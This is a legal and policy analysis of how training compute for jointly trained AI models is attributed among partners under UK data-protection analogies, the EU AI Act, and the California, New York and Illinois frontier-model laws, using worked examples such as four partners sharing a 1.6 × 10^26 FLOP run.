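Published weights let others reuse, modify or adapt the model, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, and the ICO considers such a release irreversible. If the rule assigned the run to whoever controls the model after publication, the run would count toward no one's total, and partners could lower their totals by publishing. The rule should instead assign the run to whoever decided to publish, because that party was the last one able to prevent the release. For BLOOM, this would be the BigScience collaboration.

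Finally, the partners may sell the model. Suppose B sells the weights and all its rights to another company, E. If the compute moves with the rights, E's total rises by 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and B's falls from 1.8 × 10^26 to 0.2 × 10^26. B could then start another large project under the lighter checks, even though its staff would still have what they learned from the first run. It would be safer to count the run in both companies' totals. New York's legislators drafted a rule on transfers of rights but later dropped it.

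Rights can also change without a sale. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its licence to OpenAI's models was no longer exclusive. A rule that assigned training runs based on exclusive rights would have produced different results for the same model before and after that announcement.

### Checks come before the weights exist

A cloud provider checks a customer before renting out the chips, when there are no trained weights yet. A rule that assigns the run to whoever holds the weights therefore has to rely on a contract or a forecast. The partners themselves may not know who will hold the weights. For example, SpaceX and Cursor began working together while SpaceX could still choose whether to buy Cursor, and who ended up with the model could have depended on that choice.

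One reply is that partners can declare in advance who will hold the weights and correct the declaration if their plans change. The European Commission already handles compute estimates in a similar way. A provider whose estimate before the main run is below the threshold for systemic risk should keep monitoring actual and expected compute use in case the model crosses the threshold. A provider that has persuaded the Commission to exempt a model must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

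A wrong forecast of the holder is harder to correct, though. Suppose the partners name D as the holder, the cloud provider checks D closely, and after training the partners give the model to C. A corrected declaration would reveal that C has the model, but C would have received it without the checks. A declaration would work better if nobody could receive the weights before passing the same checks as the declared holder. The partners should also declare anyone with an option to acquire the model later.

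The declaration would also have to cover the training period. Developers save copies of a model during training, and a copy from near the end may be almost as capable as the finished model. In Covenant-72B, every participant had the current model after each round. A partner with no rights to the final weights may therefore still have a copy that is close to the final model.

### Naming a convenient holder

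A declaration also lets partners choose who faces the checks. Suppose A, B, C and D create a new company to hold the weights, and the company gives each of them access to the model. The company's total is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so it enters the stricter tier. But it has no history, few staff and little money, so checking it would reveal very little and a fine would be hard to collect. None of the run would count towards the four organisations' own totals.

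Under data protection law, the ICO looks at who has "genuine, real-life influence and control", which a contract does not necessarily determine. Under the same approach, A would count as a holder if its managers decided what the new company did with the model. But the regulator would first have to find out who was making the decisions, which may take longer than a cloud provider is willing to wait.

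Joint liability would remove some of the incentive to use a weak company. According to the ICO's *What does it mean if you are joint controllers?*, each organisation that jointly controls personal data is liable for the entire damage, unless it can prove that it was not responsible in any way for the event that caused it. An organisation that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others. If the same applied to joint runs, a victim could sue the richest partner, whichever company held the weights. But liability is decided after the damage, so it doesn't help a cloud provider choose a tier beforehand.

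Counting the run toward every party that has a copy of the weights would include partners that receive them from the new company, but not a partner that uses the model on the company's servers, even if that partner could demand a copy at any time.

Attributing the company's run to its members would catch that partner, but the regulator has to decide which members to include. Including all of them restores the full count, while including only a majority owner would let four equal owners escape. A middle course is to count the run toward the company and toward any member that can, on its own, make the company run the model, hand over a copy or publish the weights. If no member can do this alone and the company has no other business, the regulator could include all of them. This would also affect honest partners who set up a company for convenience, but they chose that structure.

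### Naming a coordinator

A coordinator has an advantage over a future weight holder because it exists before training begins. It can sign the contract for the chips, answer the cloud provider's questions and report changes in membership. The cloud provider has one contact and keeps one file. The European Commission usually regards a consortium's coordinator as the provider of the consortium's model.

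Assigning the run to the coordinator works best when the coordinator also does most of the other important jobs, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-1. Counting that run toward Prime Intellect would make sense under almost any test. BLOOM is harder to assign, because its coordinator was a collaboration of volunteers.

The partners could also appoint as coordinator whichever member has the least to lose. If D coordinates the run in the example, only D enters the tier. The file never includes the other members' own earlier training or what they learned from the joint run. If the four organisations train another model the next year with D as coordinator, the close checks fall on D again.

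Data protection law separates the role of contact point from responsibility. The ICO allows joint controllers to name a central point of contact, but individuals can still exercise their rights against any of the controllers. A coordinator of a training run could likewise keep the records and deal with the cloud provider while the compute also counted toward other partners.

### Treating the group as one party

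Attributing the compute to the group suits runs that the members control collectively, as when decisions require unanimous consent or the weights are split among them. It also lets the cloud provider keep one file, which can stay open when members join or leave. The group does not always have to form a company first, since California's AI law defines "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert.

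Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes a large organisation that worked this way. Intelsat ran the global satellite communications network, and its member states had votes based on how much they used the system. For the first 15 years, a separate private company, COMSAT, managed it. A regulator that kept its records under COMSAT's name would have had to move them when the manager changed, but records under Intelsat's name would not have needed attention until 2001, when Intelsat became a private company.

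A training consortium may last for only one run. Once the four organisations dissolve their group, no active party's total includes its 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the people who trained the model return to their employers. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the group's total to some of the members. If B left with the weights and A had written the training code, the regulator could add the whole run to both their totals, which would become 1.8 × 10^26 and 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. C and D would stay outside the tier.

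The group rule leaves out the least compute when the members do no large training of their own. Under Forethought's plan for an international project, members would agree to stop training frontier models outside it, so the group's file would contain nearly all of their relevant compute. But the project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and those companies would gain the know-how without necessarily being members. A regulator would probably want a file on them as well.

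### Joint controllers in data protection law

Under UK data protection law, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor follows a controller's instructions. Organisations that decide these things together are joint controllers. In one of the ICO's examples, a car company and a fashion brand run a prize draw at a shared event. They jointly control the data because both decided on the draw and how to collect the entries.

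EU law uses the same categories. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020) explain that a controller does not need access to the data. A controller's role is therefore closer to having the right to decide how a model is used than to having a copy of it. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, joint control can also come from decisions that partners make separately on different aspects of the processing, if those decisions complement each other and the processing would be impossible without both. On that reasoning, a partner that chose the training data and another that designed the model could both be responsible for a joint run.

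An ordinary cloud provider probably would not be a controller. The ICO allows a processor to choose the hardware and computing resources, but the controller must make the main decisions, such as which data to use and for what purpose.

Generative AI has made it harder to tell controllers from processors. In one of the ICO's scenarios, a developer fine-tunes its model on a customer's data. The developer can be a processor if the customer has real influence over the main decisions. If the customer has little influence but their purposes are inseparable, the two are joint controllers. The ICO thinks many companies describe themselves as controller and processor when they share control.

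The ICO received 16 responses. Developers accepted responsibility for building their models but mostly rejected it for what customers do with them. One technology company argued that joint control creates confusion and that clear contracts would be better. The ICO kept its position, replying that joint control does not mean equal responsibility, because the parties can divide the work, and that a contract cannot override the facts.

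Under a similar arrangement, the parties to a joint run would state in writing who will keep the weights, who may release them and who deals with the cloud provider. The ICO requires joint controllers to agree their roles openly, but whatever they agree, each remains responsible for all of a controller's obligations. If the same rule applied to training, partners could still have the convenience of a coordinator but could not use one to avoid their own obligations.

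Joint controllers have duties because they share in decisions about particular data, and nobody has to add up how much data each has processed elsewhere, so the comparison does not settle how much compute to add to each party's total. Since each joint controller is responsible for the whole, the closest counting rule would count the run's full compute toward each partner that shares in the main decisions. That would include a funder that set the purpose of the run but not one that only paid.

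An industry body warned the ICO that a dominant party might push its obligations onto a weaker one. The same could happen when a large company trains a model with a university and asks the university to coordinate. If responsibility depended on the facts, the university might still have to do most of the paperwork, but the company could not use the agreement to avoid having compute attributed to it.

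## European law: counting for the model, then finding the provider

The EU AI Act avoids many of these difficulties because the authorities count all the compute behind a model, whoever supplied it, rather than each party's compute. They then identify the provider, which is responsible for the model. Individual contributions matter only when one party modifies a model that another has trained.

### Counting the model's compute

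Article 51 concerns models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The article does not mention who supplied the compute. The European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

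Adding partners to the joint run by A, B, C and D would not change its total of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, sixteen times the threshold. If two partners each train a model with 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP and then average the weights, the Commission counts 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the combined model, which is also over the threshold. The same reasoning applies to training runs over the internet, such as INTELLECT-1.

Keeping the models separate does keep them below the threshold, because the Act doesn't add up compute across models. Two partners could each train a model with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and both models would stay below the threshold even if the partners planned everything together. Distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate an existing one, also lowers the count. Suppose the two models of 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP are used as teachers for a third, which takes 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The third model's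 total is 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP plus the compute used to generate any private training data, because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teachers. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Commission lets developers leave out calculations that they repeat to save memory, so the lower estimate for BLOOM, 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, is probably the better one under EU law. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributed to changes in the weights. In Covenant-72B, that would presumably exclude the work of participants whose updates the validator rejected.

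### Finding the provider

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a consolidated text of the Act. Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person, public authority, agency or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. Paying for a run, hosting it or supplying data is not enough. Of the roles in a joint run, deciding on release comes closest to the definition.

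The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 apply this definition to several situations. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission changed its position on a number of points after consulting on a draft, so summaries of the draft may be out of date. In the final version:

- If one organisation develops a model on behalf of another, and the second places it on the market, the second is the provider.
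- If a developer uploads its model to somebody else's repository, the developer is still the provider.
- If a consortium has a model developed for it by different individuals or organisations and places it on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider. The consortium itself might be the provider instead, and the authorities must assess each case individually.

In the first situation, the provider may have no technical staff, while the contractor that wrote the code and knows how to repeat the run has none of a provider's duties. Assigning duties this way makes sense for a product law, because customers and authorities can hold the organisation named on the product to account, but it would be a poor way to find out who can train the next model.

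In the consortium example, the Commission doesn't define "coordinator" or explain which facts would make the consortium the provider instead. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the answer depends on "the facts and contractual arrangements", but the Commission's example doesn't mention contracts. The example also doesn't fit the definition of a provider perfectly. If a consortium publishes a model under a shared name, it isn't obvious that the coordinator has released it under its own name, and the coordinator could argue that the consortium is the "other body" in Article 3(3). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point.

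It is also unclear who counts as a provider when two partners release the same model under their own names. Both seem to fit the definition, but "placing on the market" means making a model available for the first time, so the partner that releases it second might not be a provider. The guidelines give no example of this, and Article 3(3) does not mention joint providers, whereas data protection law has joint controllers.

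The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definition of a provider and Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office now supervises many AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the developers of the system and the model belong to the same undertaking. This change treats related companies together for supervision, but it doesn't combine their compute.

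Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have published a decision applying the consortium example.

### The four partners

Who counts as the provider of the model that A, B, C and D trained depends on what they do with it. The table applies the Commission's examples to some possibilities.

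| What happens to the joint model | Likely provider |
|---|---|
| B sells access to it in the EU under B's name | B |
| The partners develop it on A's behalf, and A releases it in the EU under A's name | A |
| The consortium releases it in the EU under a shared name, with D as coordinator | Usually D, possibly the consortium |
| B keeps it private but relies on it to provide a service to customers in the EU | B |
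| The partners supply it abroad and clearly rule out use in the EU, but another company, E, builds it into a product sold there | E |
| The partners use it only for their own research | Nobody |

The partners' shares of the compute make no difference in any row. D can be the provider after contributing 10% of the compute, and E can be the provider after contributing none. In each row, the provider is responsible for a model trained with the full 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

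B's private use counts because the Commission treats a model as being on the market when internal processes that rely on it either are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. Otherwise, a model that no partner places on the market has no provider. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before release, or to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A model could therefore be far above the threshold without any partner having a provider's duties.

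Partners that plan a release should choose the provider early, because the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training ends. If they wait until the model is finished to decide whose name to release it under, they may find that nobody has sent the notification.

### BLOOM

At 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, BLOOM would normally count as a general-purpose model without systemic risk. Under the Commission's approach, the provider is usually the coordinator, or alternatively the consortium itself. BigScience was both, and it published the model under its own name, so it would be the provider in either case.

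That body was a collaboration of volunteers, though, and it is unclear who would pay a fine on its behalf. A regulator that wanted an established organisation might turn to Hugging Face, which helped start the project. Hosting the weights would not make Hugging Face the provider, because in the Commission's repository example the responsibility falls on whoever uploads the model. None of the Commission's examples makes a supplier of compute, such as GENCI, the provider.

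BLOOM may not have a provider. Placing a model on the market requires supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", although the supply can be free. BigScience could argue that publishing research by volunteers was not commercial. The Commission gives this argument some support in a footnote about its 10^23 threshold. It originally used several smaller models as reference examples, but dropped them because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. It considered such models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. But the Commission also lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and people outside research could download BLOOM too.

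If BLOOM has a provider, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply, because the model came out before August 2025. The provider might also qualify for the open-source exemption from most documentation duties. The Commission accepts open-source licences that restrict dangerous uses, provided the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. BLOOM's 13 restrictions would have to meet that test. Even with the exemption, the provider would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

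### Parties that train one after another

Organisations can also train a model in succession, with one training it first and others continuing from its weights. Further training by the original provider or on its behalf, even after release, counts as part of the same model. Its compute adds to the model's total, and the provider stays the same. An independent developer that continues the training, which the Commission calls a downstream modifier, may become the provider of the modified model.

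It is not always obvious who has modified a model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model by sending data through an online interface, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In a footnote, the Commission gives this as an example of a case where control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the downstream actor made the modification. This suggests that the company could be the modifier, though the Commission does not say so outright. Someone who downloads the weights and trains them further on their own behalf is more clearly a downstream modifier. The footnote concerns only modifications, so it does not make every holder of the weights a provider.

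An independent modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission uses a fraction because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one.

Suppose a base model has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual shortcut, that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 1 × 10^25 FLOP. Two other developers each train the base model further. The first uses another 10 trillion tokens and 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20% of the original compute. The second uses 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40%, so only the second becomes a provider. Few modifications are close to this large, and the Commission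 describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

Because the base model is in the systemic-risk class, the law presumes that the second developer's modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The second developer must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. It can limit its documentation, copyright policy and data summary to the modification, but the Commission sets no similar limit for the systemic-risk duties. The developer therefore takes on those duties for a model trained with 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, of which it supplied 29%.

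The result is less certain if the second developer starts from the first one's version. That version took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total, so the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25, which the second developer's contribution would equal but not exceed. The Commission doesn't explain which version is the "original model" when several developers modify a model in turn. It is probably the base model, because the first developer never became the provider of a new one. If each version counted as the original for the next developer, the threshold would rise at every step. Three developers could each add a third of the total they started with and bring the model from 3 × 10^25 to 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP without any of them becoming a provider. If the threshold stayed at a third of the base model's compute, they could still double the total to 6 × 10^25.

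### Two partners who add 0.6 each

The same uncertainty affects partners who modify a model together. Suppose two developers each contribute 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP to further training of the base model. The criterion applies to the compute used for the modification, not to each developer's share. If they carry out a single run together, there is one modification of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 40% of the original. It passes the threshold, and the provider can then be found as in the consortium example. If the developers are unrelated and each publishes its own version, there are two modifications of 20% each, and neither passes.

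Partners might also agree to train a model in turn, with the second continuing where the first stopped. The Commission's reason for the criterion supports counting their compute together. It thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, and splitting the work between two organisations does not make the change easier to foresee. But the guidelines have no rule for linking successive modifications, so the Commission would have to show that the partners were following a common plan. Since the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could also set the fraction aside and ask whether the model had changed significantly.

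Adding together two developers' compute is harder to justify when they have no connection to each other. The second developer might become a provider because of training that it neither planned nor paid for.

### When the original compute is unknown

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, the Commission replaces the missing figure with a legal threshold. When the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

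For models far above the relevant threshold, these figures are much stricter than the normal criterion. In the example, the first developer, which added 6 × 10^24 FLOP, is a provider only if it doesn't know the base model's compute. The effect can be greater for models without systemic risk. A third of the compute for Apertus 70B is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 67 times the fallback figure. The Apertus team published its estimate, so the fallback doesn't apply, but a developer that kept its estimate secret could leave others with duties they would otherwise avoid.

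### Reused and merged weights

The two steps can give inconsistent results. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and an independent developer modifies it using another 0.2 × 10^25. The modified model's total includes the compute used to produce the original weights, so it is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. But the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original model, so the developer would not normally become a provider. The original company is a provider, but the model it released was below the threshold.

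If the original company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. This gap can occur whenever the original model used more than 0.75 × 10^25 FLOP but no more than 10^25. The Commission could close the gap in a particular case by finding that the modification had changed the model significantly.

Merging finished models raises a similar problem. Suppose E downloads two models that different companies trained with 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP each, and averages their weights. The merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the averaging took almost no compute. If only the averaging counts as the modification, E used far less than a third of the first model's training compute. If the second model's training also counts, the modification used as much compute as the first model's training, and E becomes the provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk, without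 having trained anything. The guidelines do not explain how to apply the one-third criterion to a merger.

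## American laws: compute that a person "has used"

European authorities treat whoever put a model on the market as the responsible party. California, New York and Illinois regulate whoever trained it, so a partner in a joint run can have duties there even if another partner releases the model. Whether it does may depend on a few words about computing power that differ between the states' laws.

### The definitions

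In all three states, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Like the European Commission, the states count compute for the whole model, regardless of who supplied the chips, but they differ from the Commission in how they connect that total to a person.

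California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power on that model (as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack). The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

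The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on the same day. The version the governor signed defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates the training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. It has no separate clause about compute the person has used.

### Four partners below the threshold

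In the example with four organisations, even A, the largest contributor, supplied only 0.64 × 10^26 of the joint run's 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If each partner "has used" only what it contributed, none of them has used 10^26. The joint model would then be a frontier model under the California and New York laws, but none of the partners would be a frontier developer. The partners' other training doesn't change this, because the clause concerns the computing power used on a single model. A's pro rata total for the year was 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP, but 0.5 × 10^26 of that went into its own models.

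In Illinois, the partners' shares of the compute don't seem to matter. The model is above the threshold, so anyone who trained it is a frontier developer. This is close to a full count, but it covers only runs above the threshold and partners that did the training. The Act doesn't define "trains". A partner that only paid would probably fall outside the definition of a frontier developer, and one that only lent its chips could argue that it did too.

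Two textual arguments support the narrow reading of the California and New York wording. First, courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. A frontier model is above 10^26 operations by definition, so the words about what the person "has used" seem to add nothing if the whole run counts toward everyone who trained the model. Second, the legislators wrote a rule for combining related companies' revenue but none for combining their compute, which suggests that they wanted to combine only the revenue.

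The contrary reading is that each partner has used all of the run's computing power, because using something is different from supplying it or paying for it. A developer that rents every chip has still used the chips, and a partner whose code ran on all the chips in a joint run has used them all, whoever owned them. This reading is convincing for partners that wrote or ran the code, but less so for D if D only supplied a tenth of the hardware.

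On this reading, the clause still has a purpose. "Intends to use" covers a developer from the start of a run, before it has used 10^26 operations. "Has used" also excludes a company that downloads a finished frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute, because that company, unlike A, B, C and D, had no part in the original run.

Lawyers also describe the three laws as very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled in significant part on the other two. The difference in wording may therefore be a drafting accident, as at least one other difference probably is. New York's definition of "person" lists a "business trust", while Illinois's has "business, trust". But the similarity doesn't show which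 reading is right, since a court could also use it to justify giving the Illinois act the narrow reading.

The broader reading seems better for partners that carried out the training. The narrow reading would let a single company escape the law by splitting a run between two subsidiaries that each use 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and it is hard to believe that legislators wanted that. However, no court appears to have decided the question, and the narrow reading is a reasonable interpretation of the words.

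If all four partners are frontier developers, they will duplicate some of the work. New York and Illinois require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident involving one of its models within 72 hours of learning about it, so each state could receive four reports of the same incident.

The verb tenses differ too. In California and New York, a partner that "has trained" a model remains a frontier developer after it leaves the consortium. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains", but its legislators almost certainly did not mean the status to end with the training, because one of a frontier developer's main duties is to publish a transparency report when it makes the finished model available to others.

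### The deleted clause on modified models

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, covered models that one developer trains and another modifies. The person who originally trained a model would not have been a frontier developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version". The unaffiliated person would have been one if it met the definition for its own version. Two days later, Edly-Allen filed another amendment that deleted both provisions.

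Neither amendment gives a reason. One possible problem is that, read literally, the clause would have ended the original developer's status as soon as a stranger modified its model, so a developer that published its weights might have lost its duties within days. The clause was presumably meant to relieve the original developer of responsibility only for the modified version.

Without it, the position of later developers is unclear. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and an unrelated developer adds 0.2 × 10^26. If the original run counts toward the modified model, that model's total is 1.1 × 10^26 and it is a frontier model. In California and New York, it probably has no frontier developer on either reading, because the original company's model was below the threshold and the second developer used only 0.2 × 10^26. The one-third criterion in the European guidelines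 can leave a similar gap.

In Illinois, the second developer has arguably trained a frontier model. But the same logic would cover a student who fine-tunes a published frontier model on one computer. A court could avoid that result by holding that the person's own training must use more than 10^26 operations. It would then have to explain why partners that each supplied less than that are still covered, perhaps because they carried out the original run together.

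### Consortia and government laboratories

New York and Illinois define "person" in almost the same words. Both definitions include individuals, companies, partnerships, joint ventures, associations and committees, and end with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". A consortium can therefore count as a person without first forming a company.

Even if none of the four partners has used 10^26 operations, the group has used 1.6 × 10^26, so it is a frontier developer on either reading. The definition of "person" therefore closes most of the gap that the words "has used" may leave in New York.

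It may not close the gap in California. The phrase about groups acting in concert, attributed above to California's law, is in the other two states' laws. California's definitions for this chapter, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, do not define "person". A definition elsewhere in California law might apply. Otherwise, a court would have to decide whether the word's ordinary meaning covers an informal group. A joint company would more likely be covered, since "person" in a statute normally includes companies.

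Neither New York nor Illinois defines "acting in concert". Organisations that plan and carry out one run together seem to fit. An ordinary cloud provider that sells them chip-hours probably doesn't, because it has no part in the plan. A partner that only pays is harder to classify. The laws also don't designate anyone to file the group's reports or specify which members must pay if a court fines it. In New York, a large frontier developer may argue that someone else was responsible for any harm, and partners could make this argument against each other.

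Treating the group as the developer can also change when a report is due. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. If B is the developer and gives D a copy for commercial use, D seems to be a third party, and B must publish a transparency report. If the group is the developer, D is part of it and arguably isn't a third party. In all three states, sharing a copy mainly to develop or evaluate the model isn't deployment, and in Illinois neither is sharing it mainly for research.

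The definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which implies that the organisations listed before it are also nongovernmental. A state or federal agency is therefore not a person and cannot be a frontier developer.

Suppose a company contributes 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP to a run and a federal laboratory contributes 0.9 × 10^26. The laboratory has no duties under either law. In New York, on the narrow reading, the company hasn't used enough computing power to be a frontier developer. Treating the partners as a group may not change this, because a "group of persons" must include more than one person, and the company is the only person here. On the contrary reading, the company is a frontier developer if it helped carry out the training. It is probably a frontier developer in Illinois too.

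A company could therefore have a better chance of avoiding New York's law by training with the government than with another company. The result might change if a private contractor runs the laboratory, as is common in the United States, because the contractor is a company even though the government owns the site. State universities and foreign public bodies such as GENCI, which provided BLOOM's computer time, could also argue that they are governmental.

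### A new venture with two equal parents

All three states put heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. The definitions don't specify what control means.

Suppose P and Q each own half of a company they set up this year to train a frontier model. The company had no revenue last year, so its size under the law depends on whether P and Q are its affiliates.

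| Who controls the new company | Revenue that counts if P has $400 million and Q has $300 million | Revenue that counts if P has $10 billion and Q has $8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Neither parent | $0: not large | $0: not large |
| P only | $400 million: not large | $10 billion: large |
| Both parents | $700 million: large | $18 billion: large |

If neither parent controls the company, only the revenue of the company and any companies it controls counts. Two of the world's richest companies could therefore own a frontier developer that doesn't count as large.

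It is debatable whether half the shares give control. If control means the power to direct a company, neither P nor Q has it, since each can block the other. But under the FTC's merger rules, anyone who holds half the votes has control, so both parents would have it. A court could apply that rule, but these laws don't require it to. The contract between the parents would also matter, especially if it gave one of them a deciding vote or the right to choose the chief executive.

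A regulator might not need to decide who controls the company. If P's and Q's own engineers carried out the training, each parent may itself be a frontier developer, with its own revenue. In New York and Illinois, the parents and the company could also be a group acting in concert. Combining the members' revenue would be natural in that case, but neither law provides for it, and an informal group has no accounts of its own.

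All frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois also requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. In both New York and Illinois, the main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation, apply only to large frontier developers. Because the new company would not be large, it would not face those penalties for breaking the duties it does have.

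The revenue test can also leave the parents undisclosed. From 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement in New York and in Illinois. One that is privately held must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, which would reveal both P and Q. A company that isn't large doesn't have to file, so the regulator may never receive the ownership details that would help it decide whether the company has affiliates.

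### Universities, Empire AI and the cost of supervision

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, whose members share a supercomputer, and a related institute. The exemption for Empire AI is broader because it isn't limited to academic research. The Illinois act has no exemption for universities.

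The New York exemptions cover the institutions, not the models they train. If a New York university and a company train a model together, the company gets no exemption. But on the narrow reading, the university's contribution could keep the company below the threshold. In a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, a university that supplied 0.7 × 10^26 would leave the company with only 0.9 × 10^26. The regulator could treat the two as a group, though the university would presumably argue that its exemption covers its part in the group. A university in another state isn't exempt.

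New York charges large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of supervising them, and Illinois has a similar charge. These shares divide a government office's expenses among developers, not a run's compute among partners, and neither law specifies how to calculate them. If supervision cost $6 million a year and there were 12 large developers, equal shares would be $500,000 each, but shares based on revenue or training compute could be very different. New York's office can set the method by rule.

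The number of developers in a joint run also affects these bills. If shares are equal, four partners owe one share when they count together as one large developer, and four shares when each counts as large. The office collects the same total either way, so any extra the partners pay reduces everyone else's bills.

### New York's first version

New York's legislators originally defined a "large developer" by spending instead of revenue. In an early print of the bill, S. 6953-A, the term meant a person that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million in compute and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A model counted as frontier if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and its compute cost more than $100 million, or if it was distilled from such a model.

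The $100 million total added little for a company training alone, because anyone who had trained a 10^26 model costing over $100 million had already spent enough. The test could change the result mainly for distilled models, which could be much cheaper, and for joint runs. If the four partners' run had cost $200 million and they had paid in proportion to their compute, their shares would have been $80 million, $60 million, $40 million and $20 million. None would have been a large developer through that run alone. But if A had already spent $30 million on another frontier model, its total would have been $110 million, making it a large developer.

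This was close to a pro rata count in dollars, with a running total across frontier models. The bill valued compute at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began, so partners with their own chips would have used the same price as partners that rented them. The bill did not specify how to treat computer time that one organisation donated to another.

The spending tests were still in the law in January 2026. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* argued that they limited the law to the largest developers and made it unlikely that anyone would trigger it by accident. The March amendments replaced the tests with California's definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

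The change helps new companies. A start-up that raises $2 billion and spends $300 million of it on a frontier model would have been a large developer under the first version. Under the final version, it does not become one until its revenue, combined with that of any affiliates, passes $500 million.

The first version also covered sales. If a developer transferred its full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the buyer would have become the large developer. But if the seller kept even a right to use the model internally, the seller, not the buyer, would have been responsible. Partners in a joint run often keep some rights, so the rule might rarely have applied to them.

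In the final law, a transfer of ownership only requires renewing the disclosure statement. The seller remains a person who "has trained" the model. The buyer hasn't trained anything, so it doesn't become a frontier developer merely by owning the weights. If B sold the joint model to E, E could run it and sell access to it without a frontier developer's duties.

The legislators also dropped a clause that would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties. The clause could have helped in cases where parent companies had set up an assetless subsidiary to hold a model.

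### Federal proposals

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American companies and individuals report to it if they were "conducting" a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned to do so within six months. As in Illinois, the threshold applied to the whole run, not to each participant's share. The proposal also covered anyone who had a sufficiently powerful computing cluster, so the owner of the machines might have had to report even if it took no part in the training.

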